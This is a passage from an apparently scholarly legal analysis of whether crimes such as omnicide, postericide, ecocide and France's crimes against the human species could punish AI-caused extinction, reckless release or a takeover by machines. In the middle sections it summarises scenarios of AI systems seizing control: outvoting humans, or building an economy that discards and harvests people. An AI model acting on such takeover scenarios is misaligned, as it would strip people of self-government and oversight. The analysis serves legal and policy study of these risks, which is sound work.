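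A recklessness rule for all international crimes would also apply far beyond AI. Generals take risks with civilians' lives in every war, and governments take them when they allow research on dangerous viruses or put nuclear weapons on alert. Many of those risks may be unjustified, but few powerful states would accept the International Criminal Court's authority if its prosecutors could decide which ones were.

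It is also unclear how a court would know the risk was 10%. Nobody has a tested method for estimating the chance that an AI system will kill everyone, and informed people disagree enormously. After a disaster, judges would be tempted to think it had always been likely. The rule might also discourage developers from recording honest estimates, since a memo that said "10%" could be used against its writer, while a developer who forbade her staff to make estimates might claim she had not known.

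These arguments seem strong enough to justify keeping Article 30 as the general rule, but they are weaker against making an exception. The article applies only "unless otherwise provided", and Article 28 already provides otherwise for superiors. States could therefore define one new crime that requires only recklessness and keep the strict standard for genocide and crimes against humanity. They could address the problem of honest estimates by requiring developers to assess the risk and punishing those who refuse.

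### Punishment after control is lost

Changing the required state of mind would not by itself make the 10% developer punishable. A crime of reckless killing would still require a death. In nine cases out of ten nobody would die and she would not have committed the crime, while in the tenth everybody would die, leaving no court to try her. A rule that depends on the result could therefore never lead to her conviction, whatever state of mind it required.

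A takeover that leaves everyone alive causes a similar problem, because judges, police and prisons could act against the defendant only if the AI systems permitted it. In a gradual handover, the courts might still be open but might have delegated much of their work to AI. Reckless release, in which many people die but others survive, is the only test case where the full harm could occur and an ordinary trial could still follow.

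If humankind later recovered control, a court could try the people responsible even decades afterwards, because Article 29 of the Rome Statute exempts the crimes it covers from any period of limitation. Even after those people had died, a court could still condemn what happened. *France classifies 1943 Nazi-era roundup as crimes against humanity* (2026) reports that France's anti-terrorism prosecutor made this classification in September 2026, although no perpetrator was left to try. In the roundup, German forces and French collaborators displaced some 20,000 people and deported 1,600. Such recognition may matter a great deal to the victims' families. But France could give it only because the occupation had ended, so it would not be available if the loss of control were permanent.

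To protect collective autonomy, the law therefore has to apply before the loss. It can require licences or inspections, or limit what developers may build, so that courts can punish anyone who breaks these rules while they still have the power to do so. France's existing offence of endangering others depends on such rules. As the *Lafarge* judges explained, it punishes someone who directly exposes others to an immediate risk of death or serious injury by deliberately breaking a specific safety duty. They overturned the lower court's decision to uphold this charge because that court had applied French labour law without first establishing which country's law governed the Syrian workers. AI developers could not commit this offence if no law imposed a specific safety duty on them.

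Defenders of criminal punishment can reply that it also serves a purpose before a crime is committed. A law against murder deters people from killing and marks it as wrong. The Rome Statute's rule on attempts also gives a plotter a reason to stop, even at a late stage, because she escapes punishment for the attempt if she completely and voluntarily gives up the plan.

Deterrence works less well on a developer who accepts a 10% chance that releasing her system will cause a disaster that kills her. A prison sentence that could follow only from that disaster is unlikely to change her mind. To deter her, the law would have to punish the release itself, even if no disaster followed, and the main attraction of an endangerment offence is that it could do so.

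Condemnation in advance may do more, because a developer cannot release a system alone. She needs engineers, investors and companies willing to rent her computers, and some of them would refuse to take part if the release were legally a grave crime. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is always manifestly unlawful, so a subordinate cannot use it as an excuse. A similar rule for dangerous releases would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse. It would have much less effect on a gradual handover, because an official who lets an AI system decide on housing applications is usually not taking part in a crime and has no reason to think she is.

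## Proposed crimes of destroying or endangering humankind

Two proposed international crimes would protect humankind as a whole. Omnicide is the intentional destruction of humankind. Postericide is conduct that endangers its survival, whether or not anyone dies. No treaty includes either crime. A third proposed crime, ecocide, has advanced further. In 2024, three states formally asked the International Criminal Court's members to make severe environmental damage a crime under the Rome Statute. The progress of that request gives some idea of how a proposal to add omnicide or postericide would fare.

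### Omnicide

The philosopher John Somerville popularised the word "omnicide", from the Latin *omnis* (all), during the Cold War. He thought "war" was the wrong name for a nuclear exchange that could kill everyone. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes making omnicide a crime under international law. The paper argues that omnicide is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity, and that states need a separate convention on it.

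A crime of omnicide could fill gaps left by genocide and crimes against humanity. Genocide requires a protected group, and crimes against humanity require an organised policy. Omnicide could require neither, so it would cover a lone attacker who wanted everyone dead, regardless of nationality or religion.

The paper presents the matter as urgent because of dual-use technologies, such as laboratory equipment that can help make either a vaccine or a pathogen. As these technologies develop, many states and private actors could become able to cause human extinction on their own. When only the nuclear powers could kill on anything like this scale, a crime of omnicide would have concerned a few governments that no court could easily reach, whereas ordinary police can arrest small groups.

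A convention could require states to punish preparation for omnicide, extradite or try suspects, and help each other's investigators. These requirements would add less to existing law than a duty to prevent omnicide, since a plot to kill everyone is already a conspiracy to murder in most countries. Unlike the duty in the Genocide Convention, a duty to prevent omnicide would not depend on which group the victims belonged to.

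The Regulatory Institute has drafted a broader treaty on existential risks, meaning dangers to humankind's survival or long-term future. *The Regulatory Institute has developed a draft Convention on Existential Risks* argues that a general convention should be in place before new risks emerge, because they can emerge at any time and treaties take many years to negotiate. Such a treaty could regulate dangerous activities even when no one has criminal intent, which matters because many people who might cause extinction would not want it.

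### Extinctions that nobody wants

Critch and Tsimerman divide the ways in which AI could kill everyone, or nearly everyone, into five categories. They ask first whether anyone intends to kill, and then whether the intent belongs to a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. Only one of the five categories is unintentional, so intent might seem to be the rule. But they count an intent to kill some people as enough, even if nobody wanted the rest to die. They illustrate each category with a story:

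- *No intent*: robots gain legal rights and become the majority of voters and consumers. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve.
- *States*: governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a set line. The counterattacks escalate into a world war.
- *Institutions*: a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
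- *Individuals*: groups who want humankind dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until they have solved every problem.
- *AI*: systems that run companies build an economy that does not need people, then harvest them as fuel and building material.

Human beings set out to kill everyone in only one of the five stories, the fourth. The governments in the second want to defeat their enemies, and the company in the third wants its staff to survive. A prosecutor would therefore have a clear case under a law against omnicide only in the fourth story. The stories are illustrations, so one in five is not an estimate of probability.

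Critch and Tsimerman justify their broad count by comparing it with transferred intent. Under this doctrine, a man who shoots to kill one person and kills another is guilty of murder. The doctrine works for murder because killing either person would be the same crime. A general who means to kill enemy soldiers and kills everyone may be guilty of many murders, but he did not intend to kill everyone, which is the aim that defines omnicide.

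In two of the stories, people lose control well before they die. In the first story, humans are already a minority of voters when the farms close, and their protests achieve nothing. In the last, the survivors of a war live pleasantly under AI rule until the systems no longer need them. In both cases, a law that applied only once the killing began would come too late, even if its only purpose were to protect human survival.

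### Postericide and extinction mechanisms

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a crime of postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The crime would apply before the harm occurs and would not require anyone to intend it.

It is hard to say when humankind is nearly extinct. A small population is one sign, because too few people may lack the genetic diversity to keep reproducing. But McKinnon points out that a small population could be safe if benign AI managed its environment and reproduction. Near extinction also doesn't have to mean that extinction will happen soon. Our ancestors may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000, and a disease could have wiped them out, but they survived for many thousands of years. Conversely, billions of people would be near extinction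 today if a physics experiment were about to create a black hole that would swallow the Earth tomorrow.

McKinnon therefore looks at the causes of extinction instead. An extinction mechanism is a process that can quickly deplete the world's population or kill everyone within a short time. Humankind is near extinction when such a mechanism is operating. The prohibited conduct is creating a new mechanism or making an existing one worse.

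One of her examples is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In this scenario, the world is 4°C warmer by 2100, and governments pay a fossil fuel company to start spraying. Temperatures stabilise, but greenhouse gases keep building up. Within about 50 years a financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and warming jumps to 7°C or more.

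The danger here comes from dependence on a system that nobody can safely switch off. A society that let AI run its farms, power grids and water supply, and lost the skills to run them itself, might similarly create an extinction mechanism. Postericide could then cover part of a gradual handover. But it would be hard to say who is at fault in McKinnon's example, which is not offered for that purpose. The researchers, the company and the governments all had respectable reasons for their actions, and the person who caused the crash may never have thought about the climate.

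Nobody can calculate precise probabilities for most of these dangers, so McKinnon borrows three criteria from the philosopher Henry Shue. People should act without waiting for an exact figure if the possible loss is massive, its likelihood is significant and prevention would not cost too much. The likelihood is significant when people understand well how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are accumulating.

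Global warming meets that test much more easily than AI does. McKinnon lists AI among the technological dangers, and she sees far less evidence and reliable theory for those than for environmental ones. A developer could argue that Shue's permission to ignore the exact odds does not apply to her system, because nobody understands how it would cause extinction. Developers would then have another advantage from not understanding what they build. States could remove that advantage by requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, though this would be more a regulatory rule than a definition of a crime.

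### The comparison with drunk driving

The proposed crime of postericide is structured like the offence of drunk driving. A prosecutor has to prove only that the driver engaged in a prohibited type of conduct, driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in his blood, and not that he was likely to kill someone on that particular road. Legislators choose the limit based on evidence about how often drivers at various levels cause deaths and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

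A crime of endangering humankind would let courts punish a developer who releases a system despite seeing a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. If the release itself were the crime, a court could try her the next day.

But the comparison with drunk driving is limited. Police can measure alcohol with a breath test and legislators can study thousands of crashes, whereas nobody can measure "creating an extinction mechanism" and there are no statistics on human extinctions. A court applying McKinnon's definition directly would have to decide how dangerous the particular system was, which the drunk-driving model is supposed to avoid. To get the benefit of the model, drafters would need to prohibit something an inspector can check, such as releasing a system that has failed a compulsory safety test.

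McKinnon's account of recklessness could also excuse too many people. She describes reckless agents as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. Many developers who take a grave risk sincerely believe that the benefits justify it, so they might not count as reckless under this wording. The more usual definition, under which the court decides whether the risk was justified, would be safer.

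She acknowledges that international criminal law had no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The closest example she finds is torture, which is a crime regardless of what it achieves. National laws contain many endangerment offences, including the sale of hazardous products, so the idea would be new only at the international level.

### Why the crime protects human security

McKinnon considers three versions of the argument that endangering humankind should be prohibited because extinction would be terrible, but relies on none of them. The first is that the continued existence of humankind may be valuable in itself, as a beautiful thing might be. Derek Parfit argued that a nuclear war killing 100% of people would be far worse than one killing 99%, partly because it would prevent all future experiences and discoveries. Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do now, such as searching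 for a cure for cancer, would lose its point if they knew that humankind would end soon after their own deaths.

She thinks some of this may be true, but international criminal law protects people from certain kinds of harm. It does not exist to protect beauty, scientific progress or a sense of purpose. She therefore bases the crime on the harm near extinction would do to the people living through it, which she describes as a loss of human security.

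A narrow conception of human security covers only threats of death and physical injury. A 1994 United Nations Development Programme report took a wider view and listed seven kinds of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. McKinnon adds that security extends over time. Being safe from violence today has little value to people who cannot expect that safety to last. An extinction mechanism harms people now and makes further harm likely, so the interests of people not yet born matter too.

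McKinnon hesitates to treat security as a right that each person holds against every other. If most people freely chose to have no children and the population collapsed within a century, they would be violating such a right, and would therefore have a duty to reproduce. She prefers to think of security as a public good, which people enjoy together because institutions reduce threats in general.

McKinnon's treatment of this case suggests how she might judge a gradual handover to AI systems. The loss of autonomy comes from millions of free choices, such as letting an AI system handle one's finances or draft one's letters. McKinnon does not blame ordinary people for the greenhouse gases they emit in daily life, but she thinks some individuals and organisations have enough influence to act wrongly. By the same reasoning, a law might leave users alone and concentrate on the heads of governments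 and companies who make a handover hard to reverse.

### Objections that McKinnon accepts

May's theory requires an attack on people as members of a group smaller than humankind, so it would exclude postericide. McKinnon replies that this requirement is the weakest part of his theory and should be dropped. She finds more support in Altman and Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough for an international crime, and in the work of the philosopher Antony Duff. Duff holds that criminals answer to a community for wrongs that concern all its members. For an international crime, that community is humankind.

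She accepts that much remains unsettled, including how groups could commit the crime, what excuses would be available and what the punishment should be. Another open question is how to tell one danger from another. She cites a figure from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Over a century this comes to:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

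Suppose a company ran a project with this level of risk for a hundred years, under a new chief executive each year. If a court treated the project as one danger, the risk would be nearly one in ten. If it treated each year separately, every executive would have created a risk of one in a thousand and might argue that this was too small to count.

Two other objections concern the effects of the proposed crime. If states resisted it, the crime might weaken an already fragile system of international justice. It might also lead people running dangerous projects to conceal them, which could make a catastrophe more likely. McKinnon says either effect could be a good reason to keep the law as it is.

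The second objection is serious for AI, because developers can train a system privately and outsiders may have trouble finding out what it can do. But concealment is also a reason for inspections and for protecting employees who report dangers. A criminal law without these measures would probably work badly and might do harm.

McKinnon has continued to defend the proposal. Her chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* presents postericide as a morally required response to humankind's new power to make itself extinct. Asked about it in The New Institute's *What is hope to you?*, she said that the crime could capture the public moral imagination. That may be easier with climate change, her main concern, than with the loss of autonomy to machines, which many people still associate with films.

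### Where omnicide and postericide stop

Omnicide and postericide would both cover the deliberate destruction of humankind. Omnicide was designed for it. An attempt to kill everyone would also be postericide if the plan could work, because it would be intentional conduct fit to cause near extinction. A plot using a harmless pathogen might not be postericide, but it could still be attempted omnicide.

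Recklessly releasing an AI system is not omnicide but is probably postericide if the system could kill nearly everyone. A developer who knew that her system might kill a hundred million people, but no more, would not be guilty of postericide under McKinnon's definition, because she would not have created a danger of near extinction. That seems hard to defend, and drafters could avoid it by setting a lower threshold.

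Neither crime covers a bloodless takeover by machines. In McKinnon's example of benign AI, people might have no say in anything, including whether to have children, but the machines' creators would not have committed postericide, because nothing threatens to kill those people.

McKinnon's reason for the crime also applies to harms that the crime does not cover. She writes that a tyrannical world government could also damage human security globally and over generations. AI systems that nobody could remove would resemble such a government in at least one respect. Legislators who accepted her reasoning could therefore add a second offence of creating a danger of permanent, worldwide domination.

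It is less clear that a comfortable population lacks security. Under the narrow conception it is secure, because nobody threatens its members' lives. Under the wider one, its members might have six of the seven kinds of security on the United Nations list and lack only political security, which requires a society that honours basic human rights. They could also object that their safety depends entirely on the systems continuing to treat them well. If human security has to last, people who cannot overrule the systems protecting them are not secure, even if they live well now.

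A defender of a bloodless machine takeover could answer that well-designed systems might protect people more reliably than governments ever have. This is a serious objection to relying on human security, which treats self-government as valuable mainly because it keeps people safe. If machines could do that better, the human security argument would begin to support machine rule. A law against bloodless takeovers would therefore need to protect self-government for its own sake.

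### How ecocide has fared

The botanist Arthur Galston proposed a ban on "ecocide" in 1970, when American forces were destroying forests in Vietnam with herbicides. The Rome Statute covers environmental damage explicitly only as a war crime. In 2019 Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas, urged the member states of the International Criminal Court to consider adding ecocide to the statute.

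Two years later, a panel of experts commissioned by the Stop Ecocide Foundation published a definition of ecocide for use as a fifth crime under the Statute, as the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* recounts. In *200 Words to Save the Planet* (2021), Kate Mackintosh, a deputy chair of the panel, argues that severe environmental damage concerns the whole world, as existing international crimes do, because actions in one country can affect people across the globe. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

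The definition has several parts:

- *The act* must be "unlawful or wanton". An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
- *The state of mind* is knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" that the act will cause the damage.
- *The damage* must be severe, meaning very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life.
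- *Its extent* must be either widespread or long-term. Widespread damage may cross a border or affect an entire species or many people. Long-term damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.
- *The environment* includes the Earth's living things, ice, land, water and air, as well as outer space.

This definition is closer than anything now in the Statute to what a law on dangerous AI would need. Article 30 generally requires a defendant to be virtually certain of the damage, but this definition does not. The damage also does not have to happen, because the crime consists of acting despite its likelihood. The panel drafted the kind of international endangerment offence for which McKinnon had found no precedent.

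It is unclear whether a 10% chance would be a "substantial likelihood". In 2004, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges used the same phrase for commanders who order an act knowing that it will probably lead to a crime. They held that awareness of some risk, however low, was not enough. To cover a developer who foresees a 10% chance, a drafter should therefore say so, perhaps by allowing a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

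In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Statute. The Court still had no power to try anyone for it when the Assembly of States Parties, made up of the Court's members, began its annual session on 30 November 2026.

An amendment needs the consensus of the members or, failing that, the votes of two thirds of them. A new crime binds only the members that accept it. If a member does not accept it, the Court may not try the crime when that member's nationals commit it or when it happens on that member's territory. The United States and China have not joined the Court. A crime of endangering humankind might therefore not apply to most of the leading AI developers, even if the Assembly adopted it.

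States have rarely agreed on new international crimes. They last introduced one after the Second World War, according to Mackintosh and her co-authors (2021) in Project Syndicate. States were slow to agree on the crime of aggression even though the Nuremberg tribunal had already convicted people of it. The Rome Statute listed it in 1998 without defining it, the members agreed on a definition in 2010, and the International Criminal Court could try it only from 2018. National legislators can move faster. Belgium's parliament voted in 2024 to include ecocide in the country's new criminal code.

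### What critics of ecocide would say about an AI crime

Some supporters of making ecocide a crime value the idea because it would treat damage to nature as a wrong in itself. Critics such as the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller have objected that the panel's definition does not fully do this, because its "wanton" test allows human benefits to outweigh the destruction of nature. In an article included in the ICC Forum's *Background Materials*, Jelena Aparac asks whether the definition missed an opportunity to hold companies accountable. A new crime would not by itself give the Court power to try them.

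Hamilton (2025) argues that prosecutors might use the definition against people who are already marginalised, and that it reinforces a false separation between humans and nature. She attributes these problems partly to haste. In her view, the crime is valuable mainly for the message it sends, but lawyers have debated the wording without first settling what harm they want to condemn.

Her first warning could apply to AI. An independent researcher who publishes a dangerous model is easier to prosecute than a large company with good lawyers and political connections, although the company may create much more danger. Drafters could reduce this problem by limiting the crime to people who control very powerful systems. But that limit would also exclude someone who used a small, specialised model to design a pathogen, so it would suit a crime of reckless release better than a crime of deliberate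 destruction.

Her second point, about settling the harm first, matters even more for a bloodless takeover. If legislators copied the panel's definition and replaced damage to the environment with irreversible loss of human control, the "wanton" test would work well enough for a system that might kill everyone, since hardly any benefit could outweigh that harm. But if a takeover left people healthy and rich, the defence could cite those benefits, and a court would have to decide whether the loss of self-government was "clearly excessive" by comparison. The panel's test includes no measure of how much self-government is worth, so a court could find that a comfortable enough takeover was not wanton.

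## The French crimes against the human species

Since 2004 the French Penal Code has listed eugenic selection and reproductive cloning as "crimes against the human species". Eugenics is the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who is born. Reproductive cloning is the creation of a child who is genetically identical to someone else. These crimes show how a legislature can protect humankind from an act that kills nobody, although neither involves AI.

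### Why cloning needed its own category

In December 2002, Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of the first human clone. It never offered any proof. In April 2003, the French deputy Jean-Pierre Brard asked in *Question écrite n° 17056* whether the government would propose adding reproductive cloning to the Rome Statute's list of crimes against humanity.

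The government answered in writing two months later. It accepted that cloning violates human dignity and so resembles a crime against humanity. But cloning is not a "massive and systematic attack" on a population, so it lacks the contextual element of that crime. A bill then before parliament would therefore create a new category of crime. The International Criminal Court could try cloning only if states amended its Statute, and the first conference that could do so would meet in July 2009 at the earliest.

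The answer made the test too strict, since an attack need not be both massive and systematic, but its conclusion still seems right. A doctor who clones one child in a clinic does not commit an attack in the legal sense, and every adult involved may have consented.

Eugenics was already an offence under a 1994 law, which placed it under the heading "protection of the human species", as the *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995* (1995) explains. In 2004 parliament moved it next to crimes against humanity and added cloning. The government had first proposed 20 years in prison for cloning, as *FRANCE* (Noisette, 2003) reported, but parliament chose 30.

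### The offences and their limits

Article 16-4 of the Civil Code begins with the general principle that "No one may harm the integrity of the human species" (translation from French Business Law's *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code*). It then prohibits cloning, eugenic practices that tend to organise the selection of persons, and changing genetic characteristics in order to modify a person's descendants.

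The Penal Code attaches its heaviest penalties to more specific acts:

- *Article 214-1* punishes anyone who carries out a eugenic practice that tends to organise the selection of persons. The maximum is 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million.
- *Article 214-2* sets the same penalties for a procedure intended to produce a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead.
- *Article 214-3* raises the prison term to life if an organised gang commits either crime.
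- *Article 214-4* also allows life imprisonment for joining a group or agreement to prepare either crime, once there has been at least one concrete act of preparation.

A doctor who acts alone in cloning a child faces a shorter sentence than members of a group that has only begun preparing to clone one. Companies can also commit these crimes, according to *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* (2005), a legal summary by AP-HP, the Paris public hospital system.

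These articles do not mention changing the genes of descendants. The omission is odd, because an edited embryo could introduce something new into human heredity, whereas a clone's genome already exists in another person. A French scientist who edited an embryo and brought it to birth would breach Article 16-4, and probably the rules on embryo research, for which the 2004 law set a maximum sentence of seven years. To convict the scientist of a crime against the human species, a prosecutor would have to show that the editing was a eugenic practice.

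According to French Business Law's *Article 7 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*, these crimes have a limitation period of 30 years, compared with 20 for most serious crimes and none for crimes against humanity. The 2004 law starts the period for cloning only when the cloned child comes of age, so a prosecutor could still bring a case when the clone was 47. A similar rule would suit a gradual loss of control to machines, which people might recognise only decades after the decisive steps.

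In August 2004 the deputy Georges Fenech asked, in *Question écrite n° 46147*, how the government would use the new law against sects that promote cloning. The justice minister replied that France could prosecute a French national who committed one of these crimes in another country, even if that country allowed the act and made no complaint. But prosecutors would have to show that the sect had laboratories or companies and was actively pursuing its plans, for example by looking for egg or sperm donors. Advertising eugenics or cloning is a separate, lesser offence.

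No well-known prosecution has tested Articles 214-1 to 214-4. The lack of cloning cases may mean that the law deters people, or only that cloning a human being is very difficult. In 2002, 3 to 5% of attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy. For eugenics, a more likely explanation is that nobody is sure what the word covers.

### When many private choices add up

In *Eugenics* (2021), France's national bioethics committee (CCNE) tried to settle what the term means. It drew three criteria from the history of eugenics: an aim of improving the species, a coercive state policy, and procedures for selecting individuals. The committee concluded that prenatal testing is not eugenics because, although it can involve selection, parents who use it are making a decision about their own family and have no plan for the species.

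The CCNE acknowledges that the law does not distinguish between public and private eugenics. A year earlier, its glossary had defined eugenics more broadly, to include decisions by parents or doctors who refuse to accept disability. Judges must interpret criminal law strictly, so they would probably prefer the narrower definition. But a crime that carries 30 years in prison should not depend on a word that an expert committee has defined in two ways.

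The committee was still uneasy about the combined effect of private choices. It reported that over 95% of pregnancies with a prenatal diagnosis of Down's syndrome are terminated, and suggested that social pressure and a lack of support for families may be partly responsible. A gradual handover to AI would also consist of many free choices that nearly all go the same way.

A criminal law built on the French model would not cover such choices. The CCNE instead holds the state responsible for keeping the less popular choice realistic by funding research, care and places for disabled people. The equivalent for AI might be a duty on governments to keep enough trained officials and working manual procedures that they can still refuse automation. That duty seems more useful against a gradual handover to machines than any new crime.

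### Treaties and declarations on the human genome

The main treaty in this field is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* points out that this rules out even a heritable change meant to spare a child a lethal disease. The *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) gives as the reason that genetics may endanger "the human species itself", as well as individuals and society.

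Article 26 lets states restrict some of the convention's protections for public safety or public health, but it does not let them restrict Article 13, which prohibits heritable changes. A government therefore cannot defend such changes by listing their benefits. The proposed definition of ecocide leaves room for that defence, but a treaty on collective autonomy could rule it out with a clause like Article 26.

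Article 13 has remained unchanged for almost three decades. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) kept the wording and clarified that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation. But the convention lets each state choose its own sanctions. It bound only 29 countries in 2022, according to Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, and Britain, the United States and China are not among them.

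UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) applies worldwide but is not binding. It calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", which avoids suggesting that humankind owns it. The declaration rejects reproductive cloning, but says only that changes to the germ line (eggs, sperm and embryos) could be contrary to human dignity.

France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Almost no government wanted to allow cloned babies, but some insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. The talks ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (Annas, 2019, *The Bioethics of Germline Gene Editing*). States that agree an AI takeover should be prohibited could likewise fail to secure a binding treaty if they tie that ban to disputed rules on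 ordinary AI research.

### The 2002 proposal for a species treaty

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), Annas, Andrews and Isasi drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would oblige states to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo. They also wanted both acts to become international crimes. They thought the International Criminal Court should eventually try these crimes, but that establishing them mattered more than widening the Court's definition of crimes against humanity.

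Annas and colleagues base their main argument about the species on a prediction that, if parents could order "better" children, a new kind of human being might emerge. These "posthumans" might regard everyone else as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might attack first out of fear. The argument depends on a long chain of events, and the worst of them, genocide and slavery, are already crimes. It is a reason for caution, but it hardly shows that an edited embryo is a potential weapon of mass destruction, as they suggest.

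They have a better argument about who should decide. Changing the human species affects everyone, so no scientist or company has the right to do it alone. Only a body that represents everyone on Earth should decide, and a ban would place the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. This argument concerns collective autonomy more than genes, so it applies at least as well to a company whose AI system might take control of human affairs. Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention has a weaker version of the same idea, since it requires states to hold public discussion of the fundamental questions that biology and medicine raise.

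The biotechnology writer Gregory Stock objected that such a treaty would be unenforceable, because every country could profit by leaving it and capturing the market. Opponents of AI treaties often make the same point. The problem is serious, but so far no government has officially hosted human cloning for profit.

### Habermas on being designed by others

Kornienko (2025) observes in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* that many critics of genetic enhancement worry less about the species than about fairness or the child's autonomy. In 1974 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that cloning deprives the child of a freedom that depends on ignorance. A clone of a famous pianist would grow up knowing, or believing she knew, what her body and talents would become, and everyone around her would know or believe it too.

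In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas argues more broadly that a person must be able to see herself as the author of her life in order to lead a life of her own. A child can contest her upbringing. If her parents want her to be a violinist, she can argue with them, give up the violin and later decide that they were wrong. If they chose her genes for the same purpose, they made that choice before she existed, and she cannot revise it. She also has no comparable power over them. Habermas thinks such choices damage both the equality between generations and the child's authorship of her life. He makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, because one can presume that the child would agree.

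An obvious reply is that nobody chooses her own genes, and a child cannot revise the results of chance either. Habermas could answer that genes left to chance are not part of anyone's plan, so they do not make her subordinate to anyone. But this answer seems to require that she feel bound by her parents' plan, and she might ignore it, for example by becoming a lawyer when they chose her genes for music.

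The same reply applies to any law that treats genes as the essence of a person or a species. UNESCO's declaration warns against reducing people to their genetic characteristics and says that the genome naturally evolves. The CCNE estimates that each person carries about 3 million genetic variations, around 100 of them harmful, so there is no standard human genome whose integrity a court could inspect.

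If parents may presume a child's consent to removing a terrible disease, they might also presume it for a stronger immune system, which would help with almost any plan of life. People disagree about which other advantages are as widely useful, so Habermas's line between treatment and enhancement is also hard to draw. His argument still explains how someone could wrong a child who turns out healthy, talented and happy.

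This makes Habermas's argument a good one against a bloodless takeover. A child born afterwards would live under terms set by others that she could never revise, however comfortable they were. The reply that genes are not destiny would not help the defence, because people in a takeover are by definition unable to overrule the systems. The argument would still need a limit, since every generation leaves its children with things they cannot undo, such as a changed climate. And a person who had lost only her collective autonomy might remain the author of her private life, which was Habermas's main concern in the book.

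### What the French model would and would not cover

None of the four test cases falls under the French crimes. Killing everyone does not involve selecting among people, and a takeover or a handover need not involve any cloning or breeding. If people used AI systems to decide who could have children, in order to improve the species, they might be guilty of eugenics. If the systems controlled every government but left reproduction alone, the genetic integrity of the human species would be intact.

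Article 16-4 belongs to a chapter of the Civil Code on respect for the human body, and its other sentences all concern heredity. This would weaken a prosecutor's argument that "integrity" includes self-government. Even if a court accepted the argument, the Penal Code would need a new article, because it does not punish harm to the species' integrity in general.

The cloning offence would be a useful model for a crime against collective autonomy. The prosecution has to prove what the defendant did and what the procedure was for, but it does not have to prove the number of victims, an attack or an intention to destroy a group. The clone's happiness is no defence. The new crime could similarly apply as soon as someone put a prohibited system into operation, even if the population was content.

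Defining that system would be the hard part. A laboratory can compare two people's DNA and show that one is a clone of the other, but no comparable test shows that people have lost the ability to overrule a machine. If the drafters used a broad phrase such as "undermining human control", they would probably create an offence like the eugenics one, which conveys strong disapproval but leaves people unsure what it forbids.

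### He Jiankui and mitochondrial donation

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines prohibited the experiment, but no specific crime covered it, so in 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. The court also found that he had used forged ethics documents. China did not make it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos until a new law in 2021.

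The case shows that guidelines do little to stop someone who works in secret. The authorities acted only after the twins were born, and the edits are irreversible. A specific criminal offence might have deterred him, or at least made the colleagues he depended on more reluctant to help.

Britain relaxed its limits openly when Parliament approved mitochondrial donation in 2015, after years of public consultation. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, contain a few genes of their own that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease. To avoid this, doctors move the DNA from the nucleus of a fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial genes on to her own children. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025.

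The British government admitted that mitochondrial donation changes the germ line but declined to call it genetic modification, a term it reserved for changes to nuclear DNA. Critics could reasonably see this as adjusting the definition to suit the treatment. An AI law that depended on a technical term such as "superintelligence" would invite any government that wanted the benefits of a particular system to define the term so that it excluded that system.

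In terms of collective autonomy, though, the British decision was a success. Elected representatives debated and voted on the change, a regulator must approve each patient's treatment, and parliament can still repeal the law. A rule protecting people's power to make such decisions would have given no grounds for blocking this one.

Three edited children and eight births after mitochondrial donation leave human heredity almost unchanged, so a limit on changing the genome can still protect it after an occasional breach. China had time to write a better law after He's experiment, but it might not have time after the release of an AI system that nobody could control.

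## States' duties to protect survival and self-determination

The Chinese court could punish He Jiankui only after the children were born. A government's duties can begin earlier, because it may have to prevent a harm as well as punish it. Such duties also avoid many of the difficulties of criminal law, because a state that complains about another has to prove only that the other state failed in its duty, not special intent, an organised attack or any individual's state of mind. The duty to prevent genocide works this way, but it applies only when a protected group is in danger. States also have broader duties to protect life, to avoid harming one another and to respect peoples' right to govern themselves.

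### Nuclear weapons and the survival of a state

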